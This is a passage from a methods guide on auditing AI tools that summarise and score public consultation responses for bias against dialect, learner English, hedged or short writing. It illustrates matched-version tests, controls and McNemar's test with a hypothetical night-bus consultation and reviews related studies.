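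The quality of the original writing mattered much more. Two language models rated all 182 comments from 1 to 5 on content, organisation, language use, vocabulary and mechanics, and people settled the larger disagreements. Each extra point of average quality was associated with a similarity 0.094 higher, and average quality explained 57% of the variation between comments. Organisation and content were the strongest predictors, followed by vocabulary and language use. Mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitalisation) was much weaker, though according to one passage in the paper it had no influence.

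The researchers conclude that models respond to the substance of an argument and not to surface errors. The ratings do not fully support that distinction, because the researchers count vocabulary and language use as substance. Language use includes grammatical accuracy and sentence variety, which are part of register. A resident can make a good argument for the night bus with a small vocabulary and simple sentences.

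The ratings also don't show what caused the difference in similarity. People who organise their arguments well may also write longer comments, and length may itself affect similarity, but the analysis did not adjust for it. To learn whether vocabulary itself matters, an auditor would have to change it while keeping the claims the same.

The occupation results show that an average similarity score can miss serious omissions. Attributing a comment to a street vendor instead of a financial analyst lowered similarity by only about 0.01. But in one extreme case, a model summarised a comment in detail when it carried no name or occupation, and reduced the same text to "No further substantive feedback was provided" when it was attributed to a street vendor. Errors in a comment might likewise have little average effect but occasionally cause a model to drop a claim. Kim and colleagues did not check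 claims individually.

Their error test has several other limits for a consultation audit:

- **Competition for space.** The models summarised each comment alone. A model that has two sentences for one bus response can easily mention taxis, but it has to choose between reasons when it summarises 2,000 responses on one page.
- **Error rate.** The rate was roughly a third of the one the researchers cite for second-language writers. They nevertheless expect similar results for people whose first language is not English, which their test cannot confirm.
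- **Choice of comments.** Only lower-quality comments received errors, so the effect on a well-written comment is unknown. All the comments also had at least 50 words originally, more than any of the five main night-bus versions.
- **Dialect.** None of the versions used a dialect.
- **Models.** The eight models, which range from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest.

The researchers suggest that agencies probably do not need to correct spelling and grammar before summarising comments. That is reasonable for an occasional typing error in a comment of at least a paragraph, but it does not justify ignoring the errors in a short reply like version L, where they are far more frequent.

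### Summaries of many texts

Most studies of dialect in multi-text summaries have used tweets. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) found that common methods for selecting representative posts often under-represented some dialects. In 2022, researchers at Portland State University assembled 2,250 tweets on 25 topics, with equal numbers in African American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. The summarisers they tested favoured White-aligned tweets.

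Those studies are now mainly of historical interest because the software is old. They also compared tweets by different people, so they cannot separate the effect of dialect from the effect of content.

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, used the same collection to test the effect of tweet order. For each topic, they gave seven models the same 90 tweets, either shuffled or grouped by dialect, and asked for a five-sentence summary. They measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest similarity.

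| Model | White-aligned first | African American English first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of seven models | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, the group that came first gained an advantage, and shuffling removed most of it. But the effect was large in BART, an older summarisation model, and almost absent in Claude 3 Opus, although the university's overview describes it as consistent across models.

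With Claude 3 Opus, White-aligned tweets were the most similar to the summary and African American English tweets the least similar in every input order tested. The summaries could be biased, or the embeddings might place dialect further from any summary in standard English. Claim-by-claim judging could distinguish these explanations, but the study measured only similarity.

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on material more like consultation responses. They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, including tariffs, vaccination and tipping, and had 18 models summarise them. Their trained judge scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was about 0.001, so the size of the minority group did not explain the result.

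They identified unusual opinions from embeddings, where unusual wording can look like an unusual argument. But on two of the questions they also asked people whether their view differed from most Americans' views, and those who said yes had lower scores too. The two methods selected mostly different people. An auditor should therefore include rare claims among the seeds, because a penalty for dialect could be larger when a claim is already easy to overlook.

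The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its analysis does not support this. The researchers looked at how well two models represented opinions at different positions in lists of 500 and 1,000. They found no consistent pattern and concluded that order was not a major source of bias in these tests.

Cunningham and colleagues did find strong position effects when five models summarised 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. For each speaker, another model extracted what the summary attributed to them, and the researchers compared this with the original speech. Most models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less well. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the two smallest, left many of them out entirely, while the effect was much weaker in GPT-5.

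Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately, then combining the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, reduced the bias considerably. A consultation tool that extracts each response's points before writing the summary may therefore show weaker position effects than one that reads all the responses together.

The same study found lower fidelity for speakers of languages with less text online. The researchers summarised every debate twice, once from the original languages and once from the Parliament's official English translations. The gap remained with the translations, although they had expected it to disappear.

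This could mean that the summarisers were not the main cause. The translations, some of which went through a third language, may have lost details. The comparison of the English summaries with the original speeches also relied on embeddings that may work less well for some languages. The result is a reason for consultations that translate responses to test the translation separately from the summary.

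These studies differ in what they changed while keeping the content the same:

| Study | What changed | Counterfactual evidence on register |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, error test | A few errors in one comment | Yes, but without competing comments |
| Olabisi and Agrawal | The order of the tweets | No, only on order |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The language of the whole transcript | Partly, because translation may also change content |
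| Zhu and colleagues | Nothing in the comparison of minority and majority opinions | No |

None of them reworded one contribution in another dialect and left the others unchanged.

### A test with 200 sets of responses

The night-bus auditor can run that missing test with small sets of responses:

1. For each of the 200 seeds, choose one target claim and find 19 other responses that do not make it.
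2. Add version A of the seed and ask the tool for a summary of the 20 responses.
3. Replace A with D in the same position and ask for another summary.
4. Have judges decide whether each summary contains the target claim.

Only one response in each set makes the target claim, so the claim cannot reach the summary through another response. Swapping the wording of that one response therefore works here, although it would be a poor test if 40 people made the same argument. Running each set once without that response shows whether the model gets the claim from elsewhere, such as the council's proposal.

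If the summary has room for everything, it will usually include both versions and the auditor will learn little. The auditor can use a few trial sets to find a length at which about half the target claims appear, then keep that length for every run. A set of 20 is much smaller than a consultation of 2,000, so the result applies most directly to tools that summarise small batches or themes.

Suppose the judges mark the target claim as stated in 120 sets with version A and 106 with version D:

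| | Stated with D | Not stated with D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with A | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Not stated with A | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 200 |

The inclusion rate is 60% for A and 53% for D, so the estimated effect of dialect is −7 percentage points. Only the 34 sets in which the result changed contribute to this difference:

(10 − 24) / 200 = −0.07

Reporting only the two rates would hide the ten sets in which dialect seemed to help. Some of the 34 changes would have happened with any rewording, so the auditor also runs version B, the standard English paraphrase. If 15 claims appear only with A and 13 only with B, ordinary rewording changes 28 sets, nearly as many as dialect does, but the losses and gains almost cancel out. With dialect, 24 of the 34 changes are losses. A significance test can show how easily chance could produce that split.

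The other verdicts show what happened to the claims that were not stated:

| Verdict | A | D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 120 | 106 | −14 |
| Blurred | 34 | 43 | +9 |
| Reversed | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Absent | 44 | 46 | +2 |

Dialect hardly changes how often the claim is absent. It mainly makes the summary more likely to blur the claim into something vague, such as "concerns about travel costs". If the auditor counted blurred claims as included, the rates would be 77% for A and 74.5% for D, and the effect would shrink to −2.5 points. The auditor should therefore define inclusion before seeing the results and publish all four counts.

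### Why the order must be random

Suppose the tool pays less attention to the middle of its input, as most of the models did with the parliamentary debates. The same 200 sets might divide like this:

| Position of the target response | Sets | Stated with A | Stated with D | Effect of dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five or last five | 100 | 80 | 76 | −4 points |
| Middle ten | 100 | 40 | 30 | −10 points |
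| All positions | 200 | 120 | 106 | −7 points |

If the auditor always put A first and D in the middle, and these rates held, inclusion would be 80% for A and 30% for D. Dialect would seem to lower inclusion by 50 points, but the gap would be almost entirely due to position. With the positions reversed, the rates would be 40% for A and 76% for D, and dialect would seem to raise inclusion by 36 points.

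Within each set, A and D must therefore appear in the same position, with the other 19 responses in the same order. The target's position should vary randomly across sets, because the effect of dialect may differ between positions. If the target always came first, the auditor would find a penalty of about 4 points and miss the larger penalty in the middle positions. With 200 sets and 20 positions, the auditor can randomly assign ten sets to each position.

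Randomising the order prevents the tool's bias towards some positions from consistently helping one register, but it does not remove the bias. According to the overview from Portland State University, models recalled about twice as much from the first quarter of their input as from the last, even when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

A real consultation file may not be in random order. Members of a local campaign may all reply on the same day, so their responses could sit together like the grouped tweets. If the tool keeps responses in order of arrival, the auditor should also run the test in that order. If the dialect penalty is larger in that run than in the random ones, that would suggest that shuffling the file could reduce the penalty.

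## Measuring how much weight the opinion receives

A summary can include a claim but make it look trivial. "A few respondents felt that hospital cleaners cannot afford taxis" and "The leading concern was that hospital cleaners cannot afford taxis" both include the claim, but an official will probably take the second more seriously. Weight is how much an opinion counts in the output, and an audit has to measure it separately from inclusion.

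Published consultation reports show how analysts weigh opinions. The experiments on whether language models give less weight to some registers come from peer review, tweets and other uses.

### Where weight enters a pipeline

| Source of weight | Measure | Example of lost weight |
|---|---|---|
| Theme count | Share of responses counted under the theme | "Cost of taxis" falls from 12% to 9% |
| Order | Number of other points before the claim | The claim moves from first to third |
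| Space | Words about the claim, including quotations, divided by all words in the summary | Two sentences become one |
| Quantity word | Position on a fixed scale | "Many" becomes "a few" |
| Verb of attribution | Whether the verb supports the claim, reports it neutrally or casts doubt on it | "Pointed out" becomes "claimed" |
| Score for relevance, quality or substance | Change in score, in rank, and in whether the response passes a cut-off | The response drops off a list for officials to read |

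Theme counts often also decide the order in which a report presents its themes. In the Scottish Government's consultation analysis for the *Long term conditions framework*, Theme 1 is the one that most respondents raised. An undercount is more likely to change the order when the counts are close. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Languages Bill* analysis lists 326 mentions of "widespread use and promotion" of Gaelic, 236 of "redundancy" and 205 of "funding and resources". Missing 32 mentions of redundancy, about 14%, would have moved it from second to third. Further down, two themes tie at 43, so a single response could decide their order.

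Language models already contribute to such counts. In the Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* analysis, three models voted on the themes of responses, and researchers corrected the mistakes they found. An auditor should test a system like this before and after the corrections, because the researchers might remove a register effect or miss it.

Analysts also decide what to count. BBC News' *Way campaigns treated in consultations could change* describes a Welsh Government consultation with 504 responses and another 278 from three campaigns. The government counted the 278 as three responses, which reduced the campaigns' share of the total from 36% to less than 1%. Under a rule like that, rewording can increase an opinion's weight, because a tool that groups near-identical letters might count a resident who rewrites the campaign's text in dialect as a separate respondent.

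Some rules require someone to judge whether a response adds anything of substance. In one campaign, 89 emails to the Scottish Government differed from the standard text. The government's contractor, Ricardo, found that only 14 of them added anything of value and analysed those separately. A language model doing this job could mistake unusual wording for a new argument, or miss a new argument because it is clumsily worded.

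A summary can also discuss a response without counting it. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner* summary discusses some responses but leaves them out of the figures for three questions because they gave no explicit answer that analysts could record consistently. If a tool classifies learner English as less explicit, it might discuss version L without counting it, but count version A.

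For the Scottish Government's *Scotland's draft Climate Change Plan 2026-2040* analysis, researchers read past grammar and spelling mistakes and recorded the main idea, even when it was hard to extract. An auditor could apply the same standard to software.

### Coding two summaries of the same claim

Suppose the tool writes this summary when the responses about hospital cleaners are in version A, the standard English one:

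> Many respondents pointed out that hospital cleaners cannot afford taxis home. This was the leading concern. Some respondents wanted a later timetable. A few supported the council's plan.

With the same responses in version D, the dialect one, it writes:

> Some respondents wanted a later timetable, particularly at weekends. Others supported the council's plan because it would save money. A few respondents felt that hospital cleaners cannot afford taxis home.

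| Measure | Summary from A | Summary from D |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Stated | Stated |
| Order | First of three points | Last of three points |
| Space | 16 of 28 words, or 57% | 11 of 30 words, or 37% |
| Quantity word | "Many" | "A few" |
| Verb of attribution | "Pointed out", which supports the claim | "Felt", which presents it as an impression |

An audit that measured only inclusion would find no difference. As with inclusion, the coder should not know the register and should fix the scale for quantity words and the list of verbs before reading any summaries. Some departments write "felt" for every opinion, in which case the auditor learns nothing from the verb. The auditor again uses Version B, the standard English paraphrase, to see how much these measures change with ordinary rewording.

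Reporting the measures separately is better than averaging them into one score. A claim might move to the end of a summary but gain a quotation, and an average could hide both changes. If the council wants a single result, the auditor can measure the impression each summary leaves by showing it to a different group of officials and asking what percentage of respondents they think made the claim.

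Quantity words need a key because official reports use them differently. The Scottish Government's *Mobile Homes Act 1983* analysis uses a different scale from the one on long-term conditions:

| Share of respondents | Long-term conditions report | Mobile homes report |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | A small number | A minority |
| 12% | Some | A minority |
| 30% | Many | Some |
| 60% | The majority | Many |
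| 85% | The vast majority | The majority |

A scale can exaggerate a register effect or hide it. Suppose 260 of the 2,000 night-bus responses mention taxi fares, and the tool recognises the theme in 90% of standard English responses and 70% of dialect ones. It would count 234 mentions (11.7%) if all 260 residents wrote in standard English, and 182 (9.1%) if they all wrote in dialect. On the first scale, "some" respondents would become "a small number". On the second, both groups would be "a minority", and readers would not notice the 52 missing mentions. The auditor should therefore report the count as well as the word.

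The linguistics paper *few or several construal quantity and argumentativity* (2023) notes that quantity words also affect an argument beyond the amounts they express. "Few cleaners can afford a taxi" supports keeping the bus, while "a few cleaners can afford a taxi" could support ending it, although both might describe the same three people. A scale based only on amounts would miss that difference, so the coder should also record which conclusion the sentence supports.

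### Confident and cautious papers in AI peer review

The best experiment on scores comes from peer review, where a model judges quality directly. The 504 papers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote came from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. Each of the six AI reviewers read one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers then compared the ratings for two versions of the same paper:

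preference ratio = papers whose first version scored higher / papers whose second version scored higher

The table shows the share of papers for which each version received the higher rating. The remaining papers were ties.

| Reviewer | Native / non-native style | Ratio | Confident / cautious style | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 1.3 | 20% / 8% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 0.9 | 40% / 6% | 7.0 |
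| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 1.0 | 36% / 27% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 1.2 | 52% / 9% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 1.1 | 36% / 10% | 3.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 1.1 | 55% / 19% | 2.9 |

All six models preferred the confident versions, and each preference was statistically significant. Native style made little difference, and no model showed a statistically significant preference based on it. When the researchers combined the two properties in 126 papers, every model favoured confident non-native writing over cautious native writing more often than the reverse, and the difference was statistically significant for four models.

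The ratio leaves out ties, so it can make a preference look more common than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest ratio, but Gemma 3 preferred the confident version of more papers. The difference between the two percentages is 34 points for Claude and 43 for Gemma. An auditor should report both the ratio and this difference.

The practical effect also depends on the cut-off. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Gemma almost never changed its decision, because it scored nearly every paper well above the threshold. If a consultation tool lists responses that score above 4 for officials to read, the auditor needs to know how many versions cross that threshold as well as how far the average score moves.

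A model could agree with human reviewers and still show the bias. Claude's scores for the original papers were closer to the average human score than individual reviewers' scores were, but Claude had the highest ratio for confidence.

### Why the small proficiency effect may not apply to consultations

A ratio close to 1 for native style could mean either that the models ignored style or that the deliberately subtle rewriting barely changed it.

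The test in which the researchers told the reviewers to weigh style helps distinguish these explanations because it is a positive control, a change that should alter the output. GPT-5.5's preference ratio for native style rose from 1.2 to 6.8, Claude's from 0.8 to 4.3 and Gemini's from 1.1 to 2.2. These models could evidently detect the difference in style, which makes their small effects in the ordinary test more convincing. GLM's ratio hardly changed, at 1.0, and Qwen's preference was not significant. Their ordinary results are less informative because the test did not show that either model would respond to the difference even when told to.

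Four models significantly preferred native-style writing for clarity, by ratios of 1.3 to 2.1, but their scores for soundness, significance and evidence were largely unaffected. Confident writing raised all three of those scores in all six models. If a consultation tool can score clarity and evidence separately, instead of giving a single score for "quality", the auditor can check whether a less fluent response loses marks only for clarity.

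A council can use this method, including the deliberately biased reviewer, but it cannot assume that fluency will have little effect. The non-native papers contained no obvious grammatical errors, unlike version L, and none of the papers used dialect. The test also provides little evidence about a tool that maps themes without judging quality.

### Whether the added hedges changed the claim

The preference for the confident version would be unfair if both versions made the same claims equally strongly. The rewriting instructions were to keep the claims and their strength the same, but also to leave more room for other interpretations in the cautious version "where the original meaning permits". These instructions are hard to reconcile because a sentence that allows more interpretations usually makes a weaker claim.

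The researchers' rewrites of their own paper show the problem. The original says that papers with different styles "also differ" in quality. The confident version says they "invariably differ", and the cautious one says they "tend" to. In another passage, the original says a rewrite "should preserve" the content. The confident version turns this requirement into a report of success by saying the rewrite "preserves" the content. The cautious version says the researchers "attempt to assess" the result, where the original says they evaluate it.

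A reviewer could reasonably give different scores to papers that claim different amounts, but the numbers, methods and results stayed the same, and a careful reviewer should judge a result mainly by the evidence for it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) also found that all the model judges it tested marked down answers containing expressions of uncertainty and did not judge correctness alone. The answers were AI-generated and the models are now old, but the result suggests that some of the penalty comes from the wording itself.

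Macharla Vasu and colleagues then tested hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly") separately with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three, while removing boosters had a significant effect only on Claude, which suggests that hedging was the main cause. However, adding boosters to cautious papers also lowered scores, so the models were not simply giving higher scores to more certain wording. A program made these edits from word lists, so the added words may have made sentences awkward, or boosters may have clashed with hedges such as "may". An auditor who inserts "perhaps" should also insert a neutral phrase, such as "in this case", into another copy to measure the effect of insertion alone.

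Gemini's average score was 5.29 for the original papers, 4.74 for the confident rewrites and 4.52 for the cautious ones. Rewriting itself apparently lowered the scores more than the difference in confidence did. Confident rewrites scored significantly higher than the originals with two of the six models and significantly lower with another two, so an adviser should not promise residents that sounding more certain will raise their scores.

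The experiment is a reason to test hedges in any consultation where a model scores responses. The size of the effect may be very different there, since one "perhaps" in a 32-word response is equivalent to 31 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 in the cautious papers. The council also has to decide whether certainty should affect the score, since some hedges are only politeness.

### Rating dialect alone and side by side

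Scores can also depend on whether the model sees one text or several. Kondapally and colleagues tested their three models on Hofmann and colleagues' matched tweets, written in African American and standard English. The models rated the tweets for 12 traits, both alone and side by side in one prompt. They gave explicit scores from 1 to 5, as a consultation tool might, instead of next-word probabilities.

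The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, here the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

d = average(score for standard English − score for African American English) / standard deviation of the differences

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets alone, the effect for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three, in favour of standard English. For determination it was below 0.2. In DeepSeek-V3, effects were on average 52% larger when the tweets appeared together, and the share of traits with an effect above 0.5 rose from 67% to 91%. Most gaps also widened in Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. These are the average side-by-side scores for two traits:

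| Model | Intelligence, standard | Intelligence, African American English | Articulation, standard | Articulation, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.01 | 2.61 | 3.84 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.51 | 2.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 3.31 | 1.83 |

The direction of these results is fairly clear, but the size of the increase is less certain. The prompt for rating a single tweet asked only about its content, while the side-by-side prompt put the scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have encouraged the models to judge the writers. Llama also refused to rate about 40% of tweets alone but only 11% of pairs, and because the researchers excluded refusals, its two results cover different sets of tweets. Two other Llama models showed smaller side-by-side effects than Llama 3.1. The researchers do not describe swapping the order of the tweets,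 and their prompts that named the dialects always put standard English first.

Other research supports the general concern about comparison. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparing two texts strengthened models' preferences for long answers and an authoritative tone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added irrelevant features that model judges tend to score highly and found that about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of separate scores. Separate scoring has drawbacks too, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that pairwise judgments agree more closely with human judgments and that texts designed to fool a model succeed more easily when the model scores them alone.

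### Testing a tool that ranks responses

A department might want a model to pick out the strongest responses for officials to read. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks arguments in a way that such a tool could copy. A model repeatedly chooses the better of two arguments, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns those choices into a ranking:

probability that i beats j = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

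Here w is the estimated strength of an argument. Two arguments of strength 1 each have a 50% chance of winning when compared with each other. If dialect makes the model treat one of them as a third weaker, that argument's chance falls to 0.67 / 1.67, or 40%. The number of places it drops in the ranking depends on how closely matched the other responses are.

The tweet study showed the model two versions of the same text side by side, which differed in little except dialect. In a consultation, competing responses usually make different arguments, so dialect may matter less. To test this, the auditor should have the model compare version A with a response that makes a different argument, then compare version D with that same response. The model should see each pair in both orders.

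With 200 seeds, that gives 400 comparisons per version. Suppose A wins 204, B wins 200 and D wins 168:

| Version | Wins | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A, standard English | 204 | 51% |
| B, same-register paraphrase | 200 | 50% |
| D, dialect | 168 | 42% |

Dialect reduces the chance of winning by 9 percentage points, while ordinary rewording reduces it by 1. The auditor can then ask the tool to score the same texts separately. If the dialect penalty almost disappears, the department could score responses separately and let officials compare those near the cut-off. If the penalty remains, separate scoring will not solve the problem.

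The result applies to any step that ranks responses or chooses quotations from a batch. It is much less relevant to theme mapping that processes each response in a separate call, because the model never compares one response with another.

### Whether longer responses get higher scores

The evidence on length is mixed, and none of the studies here scored consultation responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher on one set of questions. In a second set, made up of conversations, rank improved by 1.66 to 3.00 places. The researchers compared answers to the same question and controlled for which model wrote them, but longer answers may still have contained more useful information.

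By contrast, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between answer length and score. Answers with the top score of 7 were shorter on average than those with a 6. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those from models trained for the task but did not score higher. A technical question can have a clearly right answer, which may limit how much length influences a judge. A resident's opinion about a bus has no such answer, so the medical result is at least as plausible a guide.

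Research on arguments has mostly measured how well models judge texts of different lengths, not whether they give longer texts more weight. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models given plain instructions performed best on the shortest arguments, and adding reasoning steps and examples made their performance more even across lengths. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the relationship between length and accuracy varied between datasets. A model could judge long texts less accurately without giving them higher scores, so these results do not show whether residents' opinions receive more weight when they write more.

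*CLEAR* (2025) comes closer to measuring scores. It had models rewrite arguments to improve them, and found almost no correlation between an argument's original length and the change in its persuasion or coherence scores. But the rewriting changed much more than length, so the study can't isolate the effect of extra words either.

The night-bus versions can isolate it, because version S, version A and the long version make the same three claims in 18, 32 and 60 words. To compare the steps fairly, the auditor divides each change in score by the number of times the length has doubled:

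change per doubling = (score for longer version − score for shorter version) / log₂(words in longer version / words in shorter version)

Suppose the average scores for substance, out of 5, are 2.9 for S, 3.1 for A and 3.2 for the long version. The score rises by 0.24 per doubling of length from S to A and by 0.11 from A to the long version. The tool appears to penalise very short responses more than it rewards padding.

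To check whether the tool gives weight to evidence, the auditor can add another 60-word version that uses its extra words to state a relevant new fact, such as the number of cleaners who take the last bus. If this version scores no higher than the padded one, the tool is giving weight to length but not to evidence.

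## Separating a register effect from chance, and testing a repair

When the night-bus auditor replaced standard English with dialect in 200 sets of responses, the summary lost the target claim in 24 sets and gained it in 10. Some summaries would have changed even if the auditor had rerun the same text. Before blaming dialect, the auditor needs controls to measure how much the output changes for other reasons, and a statistical test to estimate how easily chance could produce a 24-to-10 split.

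The evidence on these methods comes from complaint handling, medicine and tests of language models, not from consultations, but the same statistics apply to any comparison of paired versions.

### Four controls

| Control | What changes between the two runs | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same text again | Nothing | The tool's output varies at random |
| Same-register paraphrase | The wording, but not the register | Any rewording would have the same effect |
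| Shuffled input | The order of the responses | The response's position matters |
| Positive control | A fact or a reason | The tool or the audit misses real changes |

The auditor first reruns version A unchanged, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Two runs on the same case differed on a given decision 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs, where the agent had no criteria to follow. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

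Setting the temperature to zero may not remove random variation between runs. At that setting, three of the four models the team ran locally gave the same decisions every time, but a model hosted by an outside company did not. The auditor should therefore repeat the runs on the same service and with the same settings as the main test. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, measured one model's random variation on a different hosting service from its main test, and lists this as a limitation.

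The repeats should include borderline opinions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that computing noise matters most when a model gives a word a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly matters near 0 or 1. The auditor should also compare outcomes rather than exact text, because two summaries can differ in wording and still contain the same claims. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero.

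Same-register paraphrases come next. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They also re-examined a dataset that had seemed to show medical models responding to a patient's gender and writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

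They matched each paraphrase to the test edit by the share of the text it changed. For the night bus, a paraphrase lighter than B, with eight changed words to match D, might read:

> Please keep the night bus going. The cleaners in the hospital don't end their work until 2 in the morning, and they can't manage to pay for a cab to go home.

For the third control, the auditor runs A again with the responses in a new order. If shuffling changes the summary as often as dialect does, the tool has a problem that affects everyone. A tool that maps each response in a separate call doesn't need this control, but the order of the themes in its prompt may matter. Priest tested something similar by varying the order in which one system saw the possible remedies. The system chose the same remedy in all six orders for 85% of the texts.

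The last control is an edit that should change the output. The auditor deletes the taxi fare from version A, or changes "two in the morning" to "ten at night". If the summary stays the same, the tool may not be using the target claim at all, so equal results for A and D mean little. The auditor should make the same edits to D, because the tool might respond to a missing reason in standard English but not in dialect.

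### Why the direction of a change matters

It is tempting to compare how often the output changes with dialect and how often it changes with a repeat or a paraphrase. But this comparison can miss a real effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this formula:

expected disagreement between A and D = average of the disagreement between repeats of A and between repeats of D + (p_D − p_A)²

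p_A and p_D are the probabilities that the summary includes the claim in versions A and D. If they are 0.90 and 0.80, repeats of A disagree with each other 18% of the time and repeats of D 32%, an average of 25%. A and D disagree with each other 26% of the time, so a dialect penalty of ten percentage points raises the disagreement rate by only one point.

Repeating only A would also be misleading, because the auditor would compare 26% with 18% and infer an excess of eight points. The auditor can detect the ten-point penalty by running many pairs once each, using a different opinion for each pair, and counting losses and gains separately. Estimating the effect on one opinion requires repeated runs of both versions.

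So the similar rates of 14.9% and 14.1% don't show that gender had no effect on the medical answers. Yang and colleagues recommend testing direction separately. When they did, they found a clear gender bias in how models inferred people's occupations from short biographies. The night bus cluster comparison, in which dialect moved 16% of opinions and paraphrasing moved 8%, has the same weakness unless the auditor also counts the moves for the worse.

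### Priest's study of consumer complaints

Priest's complaint study combines most of these controls and is a good model for a consultation audit. The study is a single-author preprint on another task, so its numbers can't be used to predict how a consultation tool will behave.

Both rewriting models produced each of the 36 writing styles, which combined two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The three systems chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each gave a single answer, while Jev, from the company TypeSafe, gave a probability for each remedy.

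Priest explored 2,000 complaints, recorded the hypotheses and analysis plan, then tested the hypotheses once on 1,000 new complaints. This held-out test matters because comparing 36 styles, three systems and several outcomes creates many chances to find a pattern by accident.

The systems gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people. Nine of the 12 predicted differences were significant. But the differences in how often each group received money were small. The largest on the held-out complaints was 0.47 percentage points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.83), favouring college-educated styles in GPT-4o-mini.

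Individual decisions varied much more:

| System | Two styles of one complaint received different decisions about money | Complaints where the decision about money was not the same in all 36 styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

If one complainant loses a refund because of a phrase and another gains one, the average stays the same, but both decisions were arbitrary.

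Style itself explains little of this instability. Priest measured how far apart Jev's probabilities were for two texts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Same text scored twice | 0.021 |
| Same text with the remedies listed in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Two rewrites in the same style, by different models | 0.091 |
| Two rewrites in different styles, by different models | 0.092 |

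Compared with the third row, the fourth is not strong evidence that style matters. This agrees with the breakdown of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money, in which shared style effects accounted for about 1.6%, the choice of rewriting model for about 47%, and the order of the remedies and random variation together for about 12%.

Random variation may also explain part of GPT-4o-mini's 3.8%. When Priest reran identical texts two days later, 2.8% received a different remedy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second also includes changes between no action and a non-monetary remedy.

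The study's main limits are that no real complainants wrote the rewrites and that it did not test dialect or English as a second language. The prompt also stated that only about 3% of complaints normally lead to a payment, which may have kept the gaps small.

### Testing 24 losses against 10 gains

McNemar's test is the usual test for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the discordant pairs, those whose two versions had different outcomes. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that pairs with the same outcome give no information about which version does better. In the night-bus test, 166 sets had the same outcome and 34 were discordant.

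If dialect has no effect, each discordant set is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The simplest version of the test is:

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains) = (24 − 10) / √34 = 2.40

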